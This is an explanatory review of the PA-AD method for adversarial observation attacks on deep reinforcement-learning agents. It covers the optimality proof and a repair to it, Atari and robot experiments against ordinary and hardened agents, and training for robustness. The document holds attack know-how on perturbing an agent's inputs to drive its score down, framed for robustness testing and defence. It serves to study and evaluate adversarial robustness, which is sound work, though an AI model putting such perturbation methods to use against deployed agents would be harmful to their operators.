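Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the victim's weights, so comparing the two attacks is not quite even. PA-AD may also not be a realistic threat, since an outside attacker often won't have the weights.

Sun and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that the most important users of a strong attack have access to the agent's network. These are developers who want to know how badly an agent could fail, or who train it against attacks to make it more robust. They point out that Zhang and colleagues used SA-RL for such training in 2021, with the agent and the attacker taking turns learning, even though the trainer had the agent's network. Treating the agent as a black box made the attacker's task harder for no benefit. They conclude that PA-AD helps defenders more than attackers.

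The reply is convincing for testing. An evaluator looking for the worst case has no reason to give up useful information, and the older hand-designed attacks on Atari agents use gradients too. The conclusion about who benefits is less secure because it assumes that attackers lack the weights, and many developers publish their agents. *PA-AD*, a public download page from Furong Huang's Lab at UMD, offers trained victims alongside the attackers, and anyone who downloads a victim's network can compute gradients through it.

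An attacker without the victim agent's weights could have the actor compute its perturbations on a proxy, a similar agent trained for the same game. Sun and colleagues suggest this but leave it for future work, and they note that the attack is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

PA-AD may be harder to transfer from a proxy to the real victim than a simpler attack. MinBest succeeds if the victim takes any action other than its best one, whereas PA-AD needs the victim's policy to shift in the direction the director chose. The director could partly compensate by training on the real victim's rewards. The victim and the proxy would both stay fixed, so the director would still face an ordinary MDP and could learn which instructions work. But the attacker would then need many games against the real victim, and could still find only the best attack among those the proxy's gradients produce.

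## Why is choosing a policy shift as good as choosing pixels?

PA-AD's director leaves the choice of altered image to the actor and, against a victim that samples its actions, also the size of the shift in the victim's action probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that neither restriction on the director weakens the strongest possible attack. The altered image affects the game only through the victim's action probabilities, so an attacker loses nothing by choosing those instead. Extending the strongest attack's shift in the same direction is at least as harmful, so the actor can always make the shift as large as the budget allows. The printed proof of this second point has a gap that is easy to repair.

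### An attack is a change of policy

An observation attack is a rule h that assigns an altered observation h(s) to each state s. Under attack, the victim behaves exactly as if it followed a different policy on the true states:

π_h(· | s) = π(· | h(s))

The dot stands for the whole list of action probabilities. The reward and the next state depend only on the true state and the action, so two attacks that produce the same π_h leave the victim with the same average score, even if their images differ. For example, in the grid of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker reports the agent's position as a neighbouring cell, which can only make the agent act as it would in that cell. If the agent would go left in two of the neighbouring cells, reporting either one has the same effect.

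The reachable policy set contains every π_h that an attack within the budget can produce. Minimizing the victim's value over this set gives the same result as minimizing it over all altered observations. The attacker can alter the observation in each state independently, so the set contains every combination of the action probabilities reachable in each state. In the two-room game, the attacker can set the chance of going on and the chance of choosing the good lever independently, each anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so the reachable set is a square.

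The argument holds only if the alteration depends on the current state alone and leaves the game's transitions unchanged. Qiaoben and colleagues describe observation attacks in the same terms. An attacker who tampers with the victim's actions instead of its observations also replaces one policy with another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the policy change a director has learned could guide such an attack on the same victim.

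On Atari, this step reduces the attacker's choice from 28,224 numbers to at most 17. The director outputs only a direction for the policy shift. This is safe only if the longest reachable shift in the right direction is always good enough.

### Changing the policy in one state

The proof relies on a result about how a policy's value changes when the policy changes in only one state. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) showed that if two policies differ only in state s, moving in a straight line from one to the other makes the value rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant for every starting state at once. *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) restates the result geometrically as a line segment of values, with one end at least as good as the other in every state.

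Their proof uses matrix algebra, but there is also an elementary argument. Follow the victim from state s until it next returns there. Let A(a) be the average discounted reward it collects on the way if it starts with action a. Let B(a) be the average discount that has built up by the time it returns, counting a trip that never returns as zero. Neither number depends on the policy in s. If the victim picks action a in s with probability p(a), then

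V(s) = Σₐ p(a)A(a) + V(s) · Σₐ p(a)B(a)

and therefore

V(s) = Σₐ p(a)A(a) / (1 − Σₐ p(a)B(a))

Along a straight line between two action distributions, the numerator and denominator of this fraction both change at a constant rate, and the denominator stays positive. The fraction therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant. The value of any other state is a fixed amount of reward collected before the victim reaches s, plus V(s) times a nonnegative discount, so it moves in the same direction as V(s) or stays constant.

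This fails when the policies differ in several states, as Dadashi and colleagues point out. In the two-room game, a victim that always leaves but would pull the good lever if it went on scores 5, while one that always goes on and pulls the bad lever scores 0. A policy a quarter of the way from the first to the second goes on with probability 0.25 and, if it does, pulls the good lever with probability 0.75. Its expected score is 0.25 × 7.5 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.625, so the score rises above 5 before it falls to 0.

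### Why the attacker can always push to the limit

A policy is on the outermost boundary of the reachable set if, in every state, no reachable policy lies further from the victim's own policy in the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that this boundary always contains a policy with the lowest possible value.

The outermost boundary can be much smaller than the set's ordinary edge. In the two-room game, it consists of only the four corners of the square, because both probabilities must be at one of their limits. These corners are the director's four possible plans. With three or more actions, the reachable distributions in one state may form an irregular patch around the victim's own distribution. A point on the edge of a dent is not on the outermost boundary if the patch continues further out along the same line.

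The printed proof starts with a worst policy, π̂, that is not on the outermost boundary. There is then another reachable policy, π′, that agrees with π̂ everywhere except in some state s, where π̂ lies between the victim's policy π and π′. The proof applies the one-state result to these three policies and concludes that the value cannot rise on the way from π̂ to π′.

But the one-state result requires policies that agree everywhere except in s. The worst policy may differ from the victim's in every state. In that case, π̂ is not on the line between π and π′, and the result does not apply to these three policies.

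The repair is to replace π with π°, a policy that equals the victim's policy in s and π̂ everywhere else. The attacker can reach π° by leaving s unaltered and keeping its alterations everywhere else. The policies π°, π̂ and π′ differ only in s and lie on one line in that order. Since π̂ is a worst policy, its value is no higher than that of π°. The value therefore falls or stays constant along the line, so π′ is no better for the victim than π̂. It cannot be worse either, so π′ is also a worst policy.

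The paper then repeats the process without showing that it ends. It does end if there are finitely many states and the attacker moves to the furthest reachable point each time, because each state then needs only one move and a move in one state does not undo a move in another. The result is a worst policy on the outermost boundary.

The formal definition of the boundary also needs a small correction. It requires that no reachable policy equals π′ + θ(π′ − π) in any state, for any θ above zero. If π′ equals π in some state, the expression equals π′ there, so the definition excludes π′ from the boundary. But the best attack sometimes leaves the policy unchanged in a state, for example when the victim already pulls the bad lever every time. The theorem holds if the condition applies only to states where π′ differs from π.

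There is also a shorter proof, which avoids comparing whole policies. The equation for W, the value left to the victim under the strongest attack, says that in each state the attack minimizes

Σₐ p(a) · [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′)]

over the reachable distributions p. The terms in square brackets do not depend on p, so the sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Suppose p is a minimizer. The sum is then no higher at p than at the victim's own distribution, which is also reachable, and it cannot rise further out along the same line. The furthest reachable distribution on that line is therefore also a minimizer.

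With pixels, by contrast, a larger change does not necessarily do more harm. The victim's network is not linear, so a change that uses half the budget might make "up" very unlikely, while one that uses the full budget makes it likely again. An attacker that chooses pixels therefore has to learn the size of the change as well as its direction.

### Why the director loses nothing

By Theorem 7, an optimal director working with an exact actor is a strongest possible attack. The proof is short given the boundary result.

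Suppose π* is a worst policy on the outermost boundary, and in each state the director chooses the direction π*(· | s) − π(· | s). This direction is allowed because its entries lie between −1 and 1 and sum to zero. The actor solves problem G, so it finds the longest reachable shift in that direction. No reachable policy lies further in that direction than π*, so the victim ends up with exactly the action probabilities of π*. Several images may produce these probabilities, and the actor can use any of them.

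At least one director therefore does as much harm as the strongest attack. No director can do more, because the actor only produces images within the budget, whatever policy shift the director chooses. So every optimal director matches the strongest attack from every state, even if different optimal directors choose different policy shifts.

One case needs extra care: the strongest attack may leave a state alone, and the director has no instruction for that. A list of zeros does not work, because every image then satisfies the condition in G and the actor makes the largest shift it can in any direction. But the director can name the direction that would hurt the victim most. If leaving the state alone is the best attack, that direction must be out of reach, and the actor changes nothing. (If all actions are worth the same to the victim, any shift is harmless.)

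### Victims that always take their top action

For a deterministic victim such as a DQN agent, the argument doesn't need a boundary. In each state, the attacker can make the victim take only some of the actions. The strongest attack picks one of these, and the director can pick the same one.

The actor then looks for the image within the budget that gives the target action the largest margin over its strongest rival, which is problem G_D. If any image within the budget makes the victim take the target action, that image has a positive margin, so the image with the largest margin also makes the victim take it. If the director picks an unreachable action, the victim takes some other action that the budget allows, so the attack still cannot exceed the strongest attack within that budget.

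In this case, the actor has to succeed whenever success is possible, but it does not need to find the largest margin. But against a victim that acts at random, an actor that stops short of the limit produces a different policy from the one the proof relies on. The simpler cross-entropy loss does not give the same guarantee, because it can be lower on an image where the target action ranks second than on one where it ranks first.

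### A worked example with two states

Sun and colleagues illustrate the theory with an MDP that Dadashi and colleagues had used before. It has two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8. The victim's probabilities come from a trained DQN agent.

| State | Action | Victim's probability | Reward | Chance that state 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.215 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.429 | −1 | 0.2 |
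| 1 | 3 | 0.356 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.592 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.137 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Without an attack, state 1 is worth 1.561 to the victim and state 2 is worth 3.488. In state 1, the Q values of the three actions are 1.303, 1.482 and 1.811. Action 2 has a large immediate penalty but usually leads to the better state.

In Sun and colleagues' test, the attacker can change the victim's action probabilities only in state 1, by a vector of length at most 0.2. The reachable distributions form a disk around the victim's own. Each attack picks a point on this disk directly, so the test involves no image or actor. The paper shows the results as a plot. The values below are recomputed from the MDP.

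| Change in state 1 | New probabilities | Value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215, 0.429, 0.356 | 1.561 |
| Worst reachable policy | 0.351, 0.439, 0.210 | 1.379 |
| Lower the average Q value (MinQ) | 0.341, 0.456, 0.203 | 1.380 |
| Make the highest-valued action less likely (MinBest) | 0.297, 0.511, 0.193 | 1.398 |
| Make the lowest-valued action more likely | 0.378, 0.347, 0.274 | 1.411 |
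| Make the most probable action less likely (MinBest) | 0.297, 0.266, 0.438 | 1.594 |

Shifting half as far in the worst direction leaves the victim with 1.471, so the second half of the full shift does about as much harm as the first.

MinQ comes very close to the optimum here because the attacker acts in only one state, so there is little to plan. It falls slightly short because the victim keeps returning to state 1 and meeting the attack again, which the victim's ordinary Q values do not take into account.

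The result for MinBest depends on whether "best" means the action with the highest Q value (action 3) or the one the victim prefers (action 2). For victims that sample their actions, Huang and colleagues used the most probable action as the label, and in this example that version of the attack raises the victim's score. MaxDiff is no more reliable, because six policies on the disk tie for the largest shift if we measure distance by total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes). Their values range from 1.398 to 1.733, and three are higher than the victim's value without an attack.

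All the attacks in the table end up on the rim of the disk. Sun and colleagues present this as support for Theorem 4, but the support is weak because each attack's own objective already pushes it to the rim.

The PA-AD paper also claims that the values of all reachable policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. This claim appears to be too strong, though PA-AD does not need it. Dadashi and colleagues proved it for the set of all policies, where the extreme choices in each state are the deterministic ones, of which there are finitely many. A disk has infinitely many extreme points. If the attacker could also change the policy in state 2, the worst point on the disk for state 1 would shift gradually with that change, and the edge of the set of values would generally be curved.

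### What the argument assumes

Sun and colleagues prove their theorems for finitely many states. That assumption holds for a stack of 8-bit screens, but not for a simulated robot, which has a continuous range of states. The one-state argument does not carry over directly to continuous states, because changing the policy at a single point usually has no effect on the score. Dadashi and colleagues say it is unclear how their geometry extends to continuous problems. The shorter proof does extend, as long as the equation for W has a solution and the minimum in each state exists.

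If the victim's policy is stochastic, it must also be continuous, meaning that its action probabilities do not jump as the image changes. Otherwise there might be no furthest reachable point, because reachable points could get ever closer to a limit without reaching it. A neural network with a softmax output meets this condition. The theorem also requires an exact actor, but the main Atari experiments use a one-step actor, which is not exact.

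The most problematic assumption on Atari is that the attacker can alter each state independently. The victim's input stacks the last four frames, so each frame appears in four successive inputs. In the theory, the attacker can alter the whole stack afresh at every step, so the same frame can be altered differently in each of those inputs.

An attacker can do this with access to the network's input at every step, but not by tampering with the camera or the video signal, because the agent has already stored the previous three frames when a new one arrives. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, criticize earlier attacks on these grounds. They let their attacker read the agent's memory but not change it, arguing that an attacker who could rewrite the memory would have no need for subtle perturbations.

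Choosing a policy shift is no longer equivalent to choosing an image if the attacker can alter only the newest frame, because that frame affects the victim's current action and stays in the input for the next three steps. Suppose two altered frames both lower the chance of "up" from 0.9 to 0.5, but one also makes the victim easier to mislead at the next step. The director chooses only the policy shift, which is the same for both frames, so its choice does not determine which frame the actor produces. A smaller shift now might also allow a more harmful one later, so the largest possible shift is no longer always the best choice.

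The theorem still gives a useful bound in this case. An attacker who can alter the whole stack can produce every input available to an attacker who alters single frames. In an MDP, a strategy that uses the past can't beat the best one that uses only the current state. The strongest attack on whole stacks is therefore at least as harmful as any attack on single frames. This bound is suitable for a cautious estimate, but it may overstate the harm from a camera attack.

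Tekgul and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by adding the same pattern to every frame, so a frame's alteration stays the same as it moves through the stack. Their attack therefore can't choose the alteration for each state independently, so the equivalence does not apply to it either. The problem does not arise for victims that see one frame at a time, such as some of the robustly trained Atari agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

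Victims with an internal memory raise the same difficulty. One of the robot agents that Sun and colleagues attacked uses an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. An altered observation changes this agent's memory as well as its action, so the optimality theorem does not cover the attack on it.

### The director still has to learn from images

The equivalence covers only what the director chooses. The director still has to learn from images which situations are dangerous for the victim and how to bring them about. Sun and colleagues say that learning an optimal attack is as difficult as learning an optimal policy. On Atari, the director's task resembles the victim's because it involves the same images, a similar number of options and about as much training. The DQN victims trained for 6 million frames and their directors for 5 million, while the A2C victims and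 their directors trained for 10 million each.

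## What did the Atari experiments find?

In all 13 tests that Sun and colleagues ran on ordinary Atari agents, PA-AD left the victim with a lower average score than any other attack they tried. Three DQN victims ended with the lowest score their game allows. PA-AD's lead over the best hand-designed attack was usually large, but in one test it was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How the tests worked

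The tests covered eight games. DQN victims played seven of them and A2C victims played six, with five games in common. The DQN victims played without the occasional random moves that such agents make during training.

PA-AD's director and the SA-RL attacker both trained with ACKTR, for 5 million frames against each DQN victim and 10 million against each A2C victim. The hand-designed attacks need no training. To compute each altered image, MinBest takes one gradient step, while MinBest with momentum, MinQ and MaxDiff take ten. PA-AD's actor also takes one. Its advantage over the hand-designed attacks is millions of frames of experience with the victim, not a longer search for each image.

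The random attacker moves every value up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction by chance.

Each score below is an average over 1,000 episodes, followed by the standard deviation after ±. The column for hand-designed attacks gives the lowest average any of them achieved.

| Victim and game | Budget ε | ε in grey levels | No attack | Random noise | Best hand-designed attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
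|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 0.26 | 96 | 95 | 52 ± 18 | 94 | 19 ± 11 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 21 | 21 | −14 ± 2 | 20 | −21 ± 0 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 ± 12,331 | 43,615 | 0 ± 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 ± 1 | 34 | 9 ± 1 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 ± 862 | 8,152 | 2,304 ± 838 |
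| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 0.19 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 ± 648 | 1,693 | 256 ± 210 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 0.19 | 227 | 221 | 26 ± 16 | 202 | 0 ± 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 356 | 355 | 74 ± 95 | 353 | 44 ± 62 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1.28 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 ± 52 | 1,752 | 4 ± 13 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 20 | 20 | −11 ± 7 | 20 | −13 ± 6 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 0.26 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 940 ± 565 | 1,661 | 507 ± 278 |
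| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 0.26 | 258 | 260 | 134 ± 28 | 260 | 71 ± 47 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 0.51 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 5,410 ± 3,058 | 36,550 | 2,773 ± 3,468 |

MinBest with momentum was the best hand-designed attack, or tied for best, in 11 of the 13 tests. In the other two, MinQ did best against a DQN victim on RoadRunner, and MaxDiff did best against an A2C victim on Seaquest.

The most lopsided result came from the DQN victim in RoadRunner. Under PA-AD, it scored zero in all 1,000 episodes. Under MinQ, it averaged 5,765 points, with a standard deviation more than twice that average. Since scores in this game can't be negative, the victim must have done very badly in most episodes and well in some.

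### SA-RL did no better than noise

Victims scored almost the same under SA-RL as under random noise. The largest relative gap was on Tutankham, where the DQN victim scored 202 under SA-RL and 221 under random noise. In four tests, the victim's average score was slightly higher under SA-RL than with no attack. On Seaquest, SA-RL cut the DQN's score from 10,650 to 8,152, but random noise cut it almost as much, to 8,177. That victim is sensitive to noise, and there is no sign that SA-RL learned to do more than add noise.

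The claim that SA-RL fails on images is based on these figures. Zhang and colleagues had tried several training settings on their simulated robots and reported the best result. For Atari, Sun and colleagues list one learning rate each for attacks on DQN and A2C victims.

SA-RL's results can depend heavily on its settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker, a two-legged simulated robot that normally scores 4,472. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the score down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. A wider search might therefore have produced a better SA-RL attacker on Atari. But good settings are unlikely to be easier to find on Atari, where an observation has 28,224 numbers, than on Walker, where it has 17.

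### How secure is PA-AD's lead?

In many of the tests, PA-AD's lead over the best hand-designed attack is too large to be explained by chance variation between episodes. The DQN agent on Alien scored a third as many points under PA-AD as under MinBest with momentum, and the A2C agents on Tutankham and RoadRunner scored about half as many. The lead is much smaller in two tests. The DQN agent on Seaquest scored 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under the best hand-designed attack, and the A2C agent on Pong scored −13 and −11 respectively. Both differences are far smaller than the standard deviations.

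The standard deviation measures how much single episodes differ from one another, but an average over 1,000 episodes varies much less. Its standard error, which is how far the average would typically move in a fresh set of episodes, is the standard deviation divided by √1,000 (about 32). On Seaquest, the two attacks differ by 33 points, with a standard error of about 38, so they are indistinguishable. On Pong, they differ by 2 points, with a standard error of only about 0.3, so the PA-AD attacker in that test was slightly stronger against that victim, even though the episode scores overlap heavily.

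Running more episodes can't show whether a newly trained PA-AD attacker would do as well, because training involves chance and two directors trained in the same way may learn different strategies. For the robot tasks, Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers and reported the strongest. They do not say how many they trained for Atari, and the standard deviations in the table measure only variation between episodes. Picking the strongest of several attackers is reasonable for finding out how badly a victim can fail, because each of them is a real attack, but it is a fair way to compare two methods only if both get the same number of tries.

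Sun and colleagues also ran PA-AD with seven values of λ, which weighs the direction of a policy shift against its length. The victim's average score ranged from 14 to 21 on Boxing and from −20 to −18 on Pong. These ranges give a rough idea of how much the results might vary, though they combine the effect of λ with chance differences in training. Variation of this size could erase a 2-point lead on Pong but would not erase a 33-point lead on Boxing.

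Single episodes can exaggerate PA-AD's lead. In a Boxing demonstration on Sun and colleagues' project page, the DQN victim scores 69 under the strongest earlier attack and 8 under PA-AD, but the averages over 1,000 episodes are 52 and 19.

The comparison with MaxDiff gives some evidence that the director matters. Against an A2C victim, both attacks aim for large shifts in the action probabilities, but only PA-AD learns which direction to shift them. The A2C victim scored 18 on Pong under MaxDiff and −13 under PA-AD, and 304 and 44 on Breakout. MaxDiff came close to PA-AD on Seaquest, where the scores were 46 and 4. The comparison doesn't isolate the director's effect, because the two attacks also measure distance differently and take different numbers of gradient steps. A better test would pair the same actor with an untrained director, but the paper has no such comparison for Atari.

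The A2C victims withstood the attacks better than the DQN victims. In all five games common to both groups, the attacker had a larger budget against the A2C agent, yet in four of them (all but Seaquest), PA-AD left the A2C agent with more points than the DQN agent. One possible reason is that a small change in the input can switch a DQN agent's action if two Q values are close, but shifts an A2C agent's probabilities only a little. Another is that the actor has a harder problem to solve against an A2C agent and solves it less exactly. With only one victim of each kind per game, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

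### Changes smaller than one grey level

Multiplying a budget by 255 converts it to the grey levels of an 8-bit image. Twelve of the 13 budgets are below one grey level, and 11 are below half a level. Against the DQN on Pong, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most a twentieth of a level. The effects still add up over the whole stack of frames, and the victim loses every point.

If the game's frames hold whole grey levels, rounding the altered frames back to whole levels would erase the 11 attacks with budgets below half a level. On RoadRunner with the A2C victim, a change of 0.51 levels would round up to a full level, nearly twice the budget. An attacker could edit the stored image and stay within the budget only on Seaquest with the A2C victim, where the budget is 1.28 levels.

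The other 12 attacks need direct access to the numbers that enter the network, and an intruder with that access could feed the network any numbers. Such an intruder would have reason to stay within the tiny budget only if something else was checking the numbers for tampering.

The Pong result is therefore not evidence that someone could defeat an agent by tampering with a screen or holding up a printed pattern. A camera measures continuous brightness before rounding, so it doesn't erase small changes in quite the same way. A shift of a twentieth of a level would move about one value in twenty to the next level. But most of the pattern would still be lost, and the camera's noise could easily obscure the rest.

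Physical attacks need much more robust perturbations. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) developed a separate method for producing printable perturbations designed to tolerate physical imperfections. They tested it on a real robot under various conditions.

The small budgets still help a developer judge how fragile a network is, because they reveal that the victim's choice of action can depend on differences far too small to mean anything in the game. They are less useful for estimating what could go wrong in use. If all genuine frames hold whole grey levels, the developer could round the input to the nearest level just before it enters the network, which would remove 11 of the 13 attacks and leave normal play unchanged. A test of realistic failures should therefore allow changes of at least one grey level.

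### Results at other budgets

The size of PA-AD's lead also depends on the budget. No attack works if the budget is small enough, and several may drive the victim to the lowest possible score if it is large enough, so the gap between strong and weak attacks is widest somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues used seven different budgets in the 13 tests and do not explain how they chose them, so the table alone can't rule out that the choice happened to favour PA-AD.

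The PA-AD paper partly addresses this concern by varying the budget in three games for each kind of victim. For the DQN victims, the games were Boxing, Pong and RoadRunner. The paper reports that PA-AD lowered the average score more than every baseline across the budgets tested.

Their tests on BankHeist, which is not among the eight games above, used budgets of exactly one and three grey levels. The main purpose was to compare agents trained to resist attacks, but they included an ordinary A2C agent that scored 1,228 without an attack. Its averages over 50 episodes were:

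| Budget | Random noise | MinBest | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level (1/255) | 1,223 | 972 | 1,095 | 1,132 | 436 |
| 3 grey levels (3/255) | 1,064 | 697 | 913 | 928 | 284 |

An 8-bit image can store changes of this size, so the vulnerability does not depend on fractions of a grey level. PA-AD also remains well ahead of the other attacks compared here, but these exclude MinBest with momentum, which usually came closest to it in the main tests. PA-AD still needs access to the whole stack of frames at every step.

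SA-RL did better here than in the main tests. With a budget of one grey level, it lowered the victim's score by 96 points, compared with 5 for random noise. With three levels, it lowered the score by 300 points, compared with 164 for random noise. This fits the explanation that SA-RL fails for lack of feedback, since its early, nearly random perturbations affect the score more when the budget is larger. But SA-RL still did less harm than MinBest, which needs no training.

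### Did PA-AD find the strongest possible attack?

PA-AD was usually stronger than the other attacks against these victims with this much training, but the experiments do not generally show that it found the strongest attack within the budget. The optimality theorem assumes a perfect director and an exact actor, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments guarantee neither.

The exceptions are the three tests in which PA-AD drove the score to its minimum. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the victim's score cannot fall below −21. The DQN victims on RoadRunner and Tutankham scored zero, the lowest possible score in those games. A smaller budget might have been enough to produce the same three scores.

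The other ten tests have no such reference point. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The lowest possible score is zero, but the victim still averaged 9 under PA-AD. A better director or a more thorough actor might have found a change within the budget that prevented those crossings, or no such change may exist.

Small tasks make it easier to check how close an attack comes to the strongest possible one. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the lowest possible score is −200. Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD lowered a DQN victim's score to −199.45, while SA-RL lowered it only to −128 with the same amount of training. PA-AD can therefore come very close to the strongest attack in practice, but the director's task is far easier in MountainCar than on Atari.

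A later test suggests that PA-AD is sometimes much weaker than FGSM on Atari. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked four kinds of victim in each of six games and limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their limit of 1.5 allows a change of about two grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over the stack. PA-AD again reduced a DQN's score on Pong to −21, but it did less harm than FGSM in 14 of the 24 white-box tests, including all four on Breakout. For one victim on Pong, FGSM reduced the score to −20.5, while PA-AD reduced it only to −10.

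If both attacks had the same budget, PA-AD can't have been optimal in those 14 tests, because the strongest attack does at least as much harm as FGSM. The cause may be the training or how He and colleagues implemented PA-AD, since descriptions of the method vary. Their tables also warrant some caution because, on Qbert, every average for attacks without access to the victim's network is identical to the one for attacks with access, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The practical way to test an agent is to run the low-compute gradient attacks alongside PA-AD and use the lowest score that any of them produces.

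## Does the attack still work on agents trained to resist it?

The agents attacked in the main Atari tests had not been trained to resist altered observations. Several groups have trained agents to withstand such attacks, and PA-AD does much less damage to most of them. Sun and colleagues tested it on hardened Atari agents that other groups had released. When the attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level, no agent's score fell by more than about a sixth. When the limit was three grey levels, one agent lost almost its entire score.

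Most later papers that use PA-AD as a test apply it to simulated robots, so the evidence on newer image-based defences is thin.

### How SA-DQN and RADIAL harden an agent

SA-DQN, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a penalty to the DQN's training loss. Take a state s in which the agent's top action is a\*. An altered observation ŝ changes the agent's choice if some other action has a higher Q value there than a\*. The penalty for s is the larger of −c, where c is a small constant, and

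max over ŝ within budget and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)]

Training lowers this penalty until a\* scores at least c higher than every other action on every image within the budget. PA-AD's actor tries to raise nearly the same margin.

Nobody can check every image within the budget, so SA-DQN uses a convex relaxation. It computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce for those images, which gives an upper limit on the margin. If that limit is below zero, no image within the budget can change the agent's action in that state, and the method certifies the action. With a budget of one grey level (1/255), Zhang and colleagues certified every action in Pong and Freeway, over 98 per cent in BankHeist and over 47 per cent in RoadRunner.

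RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, uses interval bound propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel through the network, layer by layer, to get a range for each output. Training then penalizes the agent for the worst outcome those ranges allow. RADIAL has versions for DQN and for A3C, a close relative of A2C.

### PA-AD against the hardened agents

Agents trained to resist attacks are difficult to attack with a single gradient step, so Sun and colleagues ran every attack for 30 steps of PGD. They averaged each score over 50 episodes.

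| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best hand-designed attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 1,037 | 988 | 999 |
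| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 460 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 30,828 | 30,838 | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 | 847 | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 620 |

The hardening clearly works. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN still scored 38,652 points at a budget of one grey level, nearly eight times the budget at which PA-AD reduced an ordinary DQN to zero. In BankHeist, no attack affected SA-DQN, as expected, since the bounds certify almost all of its actions.

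PA-AD's lead over the hand-designed attacks is much smaller on hardened agents than on ordinary ones. Only one of the ten differences is too large to be chance variation between episodes. It comes from RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner at three grey levels, where MinBest reduced the agent's score to 9,808 points and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. In the same test, the agent scored 35,598 points against MinBest with momentum and 39,866 against MinQ, both higher than its score under random noise. A developer who had tried only those two attacks would have thought the agent safe. Hardening may flatten the network's response around each image, which would make the gradient a poor predictor of how the network responds to the largest changes the budget allows.

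These agents also played simplified versions of the games. They saw a single frame instead of a stack of four, and SA-DQN chose among six actions (four in Pong) instead of the full set. Sun and colleagues point out that a smaller input and fewer actions make robust agents easier to train, so the same methods might do worse in the standard setting.

### Training an agent against PA-AD

A strong attack can also help train agents to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues used SA-RL this way in a scheme called ATLA, which trains the agent and the attacker in turn. The agent learns to score well while the current attacker alters its observations, then the attacker learns to exploit the updated agent, and the cycle repeats. Sun and colleagues replaced SA-RL with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. The change matters most on images, where SA-RL is too weak for the agent to learn much from it.

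They tested PA-ATLA on BankHeist with the standard four frames and the full action set. SA-A2C in the table is the A2C counterpart of SA-DQN.

| Agent | No attack | MinBest, 3/255 | SA-RL, 3/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2C | 1,228 | 697 | 928 | 436 | 284 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 813 | 843 | 704 | 521 |
| Trained against MaxDiff | 743 | 638 | 686 | 529 | 403 |
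| SA-A2C | 1,029 | 786 | 972 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 842 | 976 | 862 | 757 |

Without an attack, PA-ATLA scored about an eighth lower than the plain agent, but it scored highest under PA-AD. Its lead over SA-A2C is clear for perturbations of three grey levels but could be due to chance for perturbations of one.

Whether PA-ATLA appears to help depends on the attack used to test it. With perturbations limited to one grey level, the plain agent scored higher than the PA-ATLA agent under random noise, MinBest, MaxDiff and SA-RL. The PA-ATLA agent scored higher only under PA-AD, with 862 points against 436, so testing with only the weaker attacks would have made the training seem to lower scores without any benefit.

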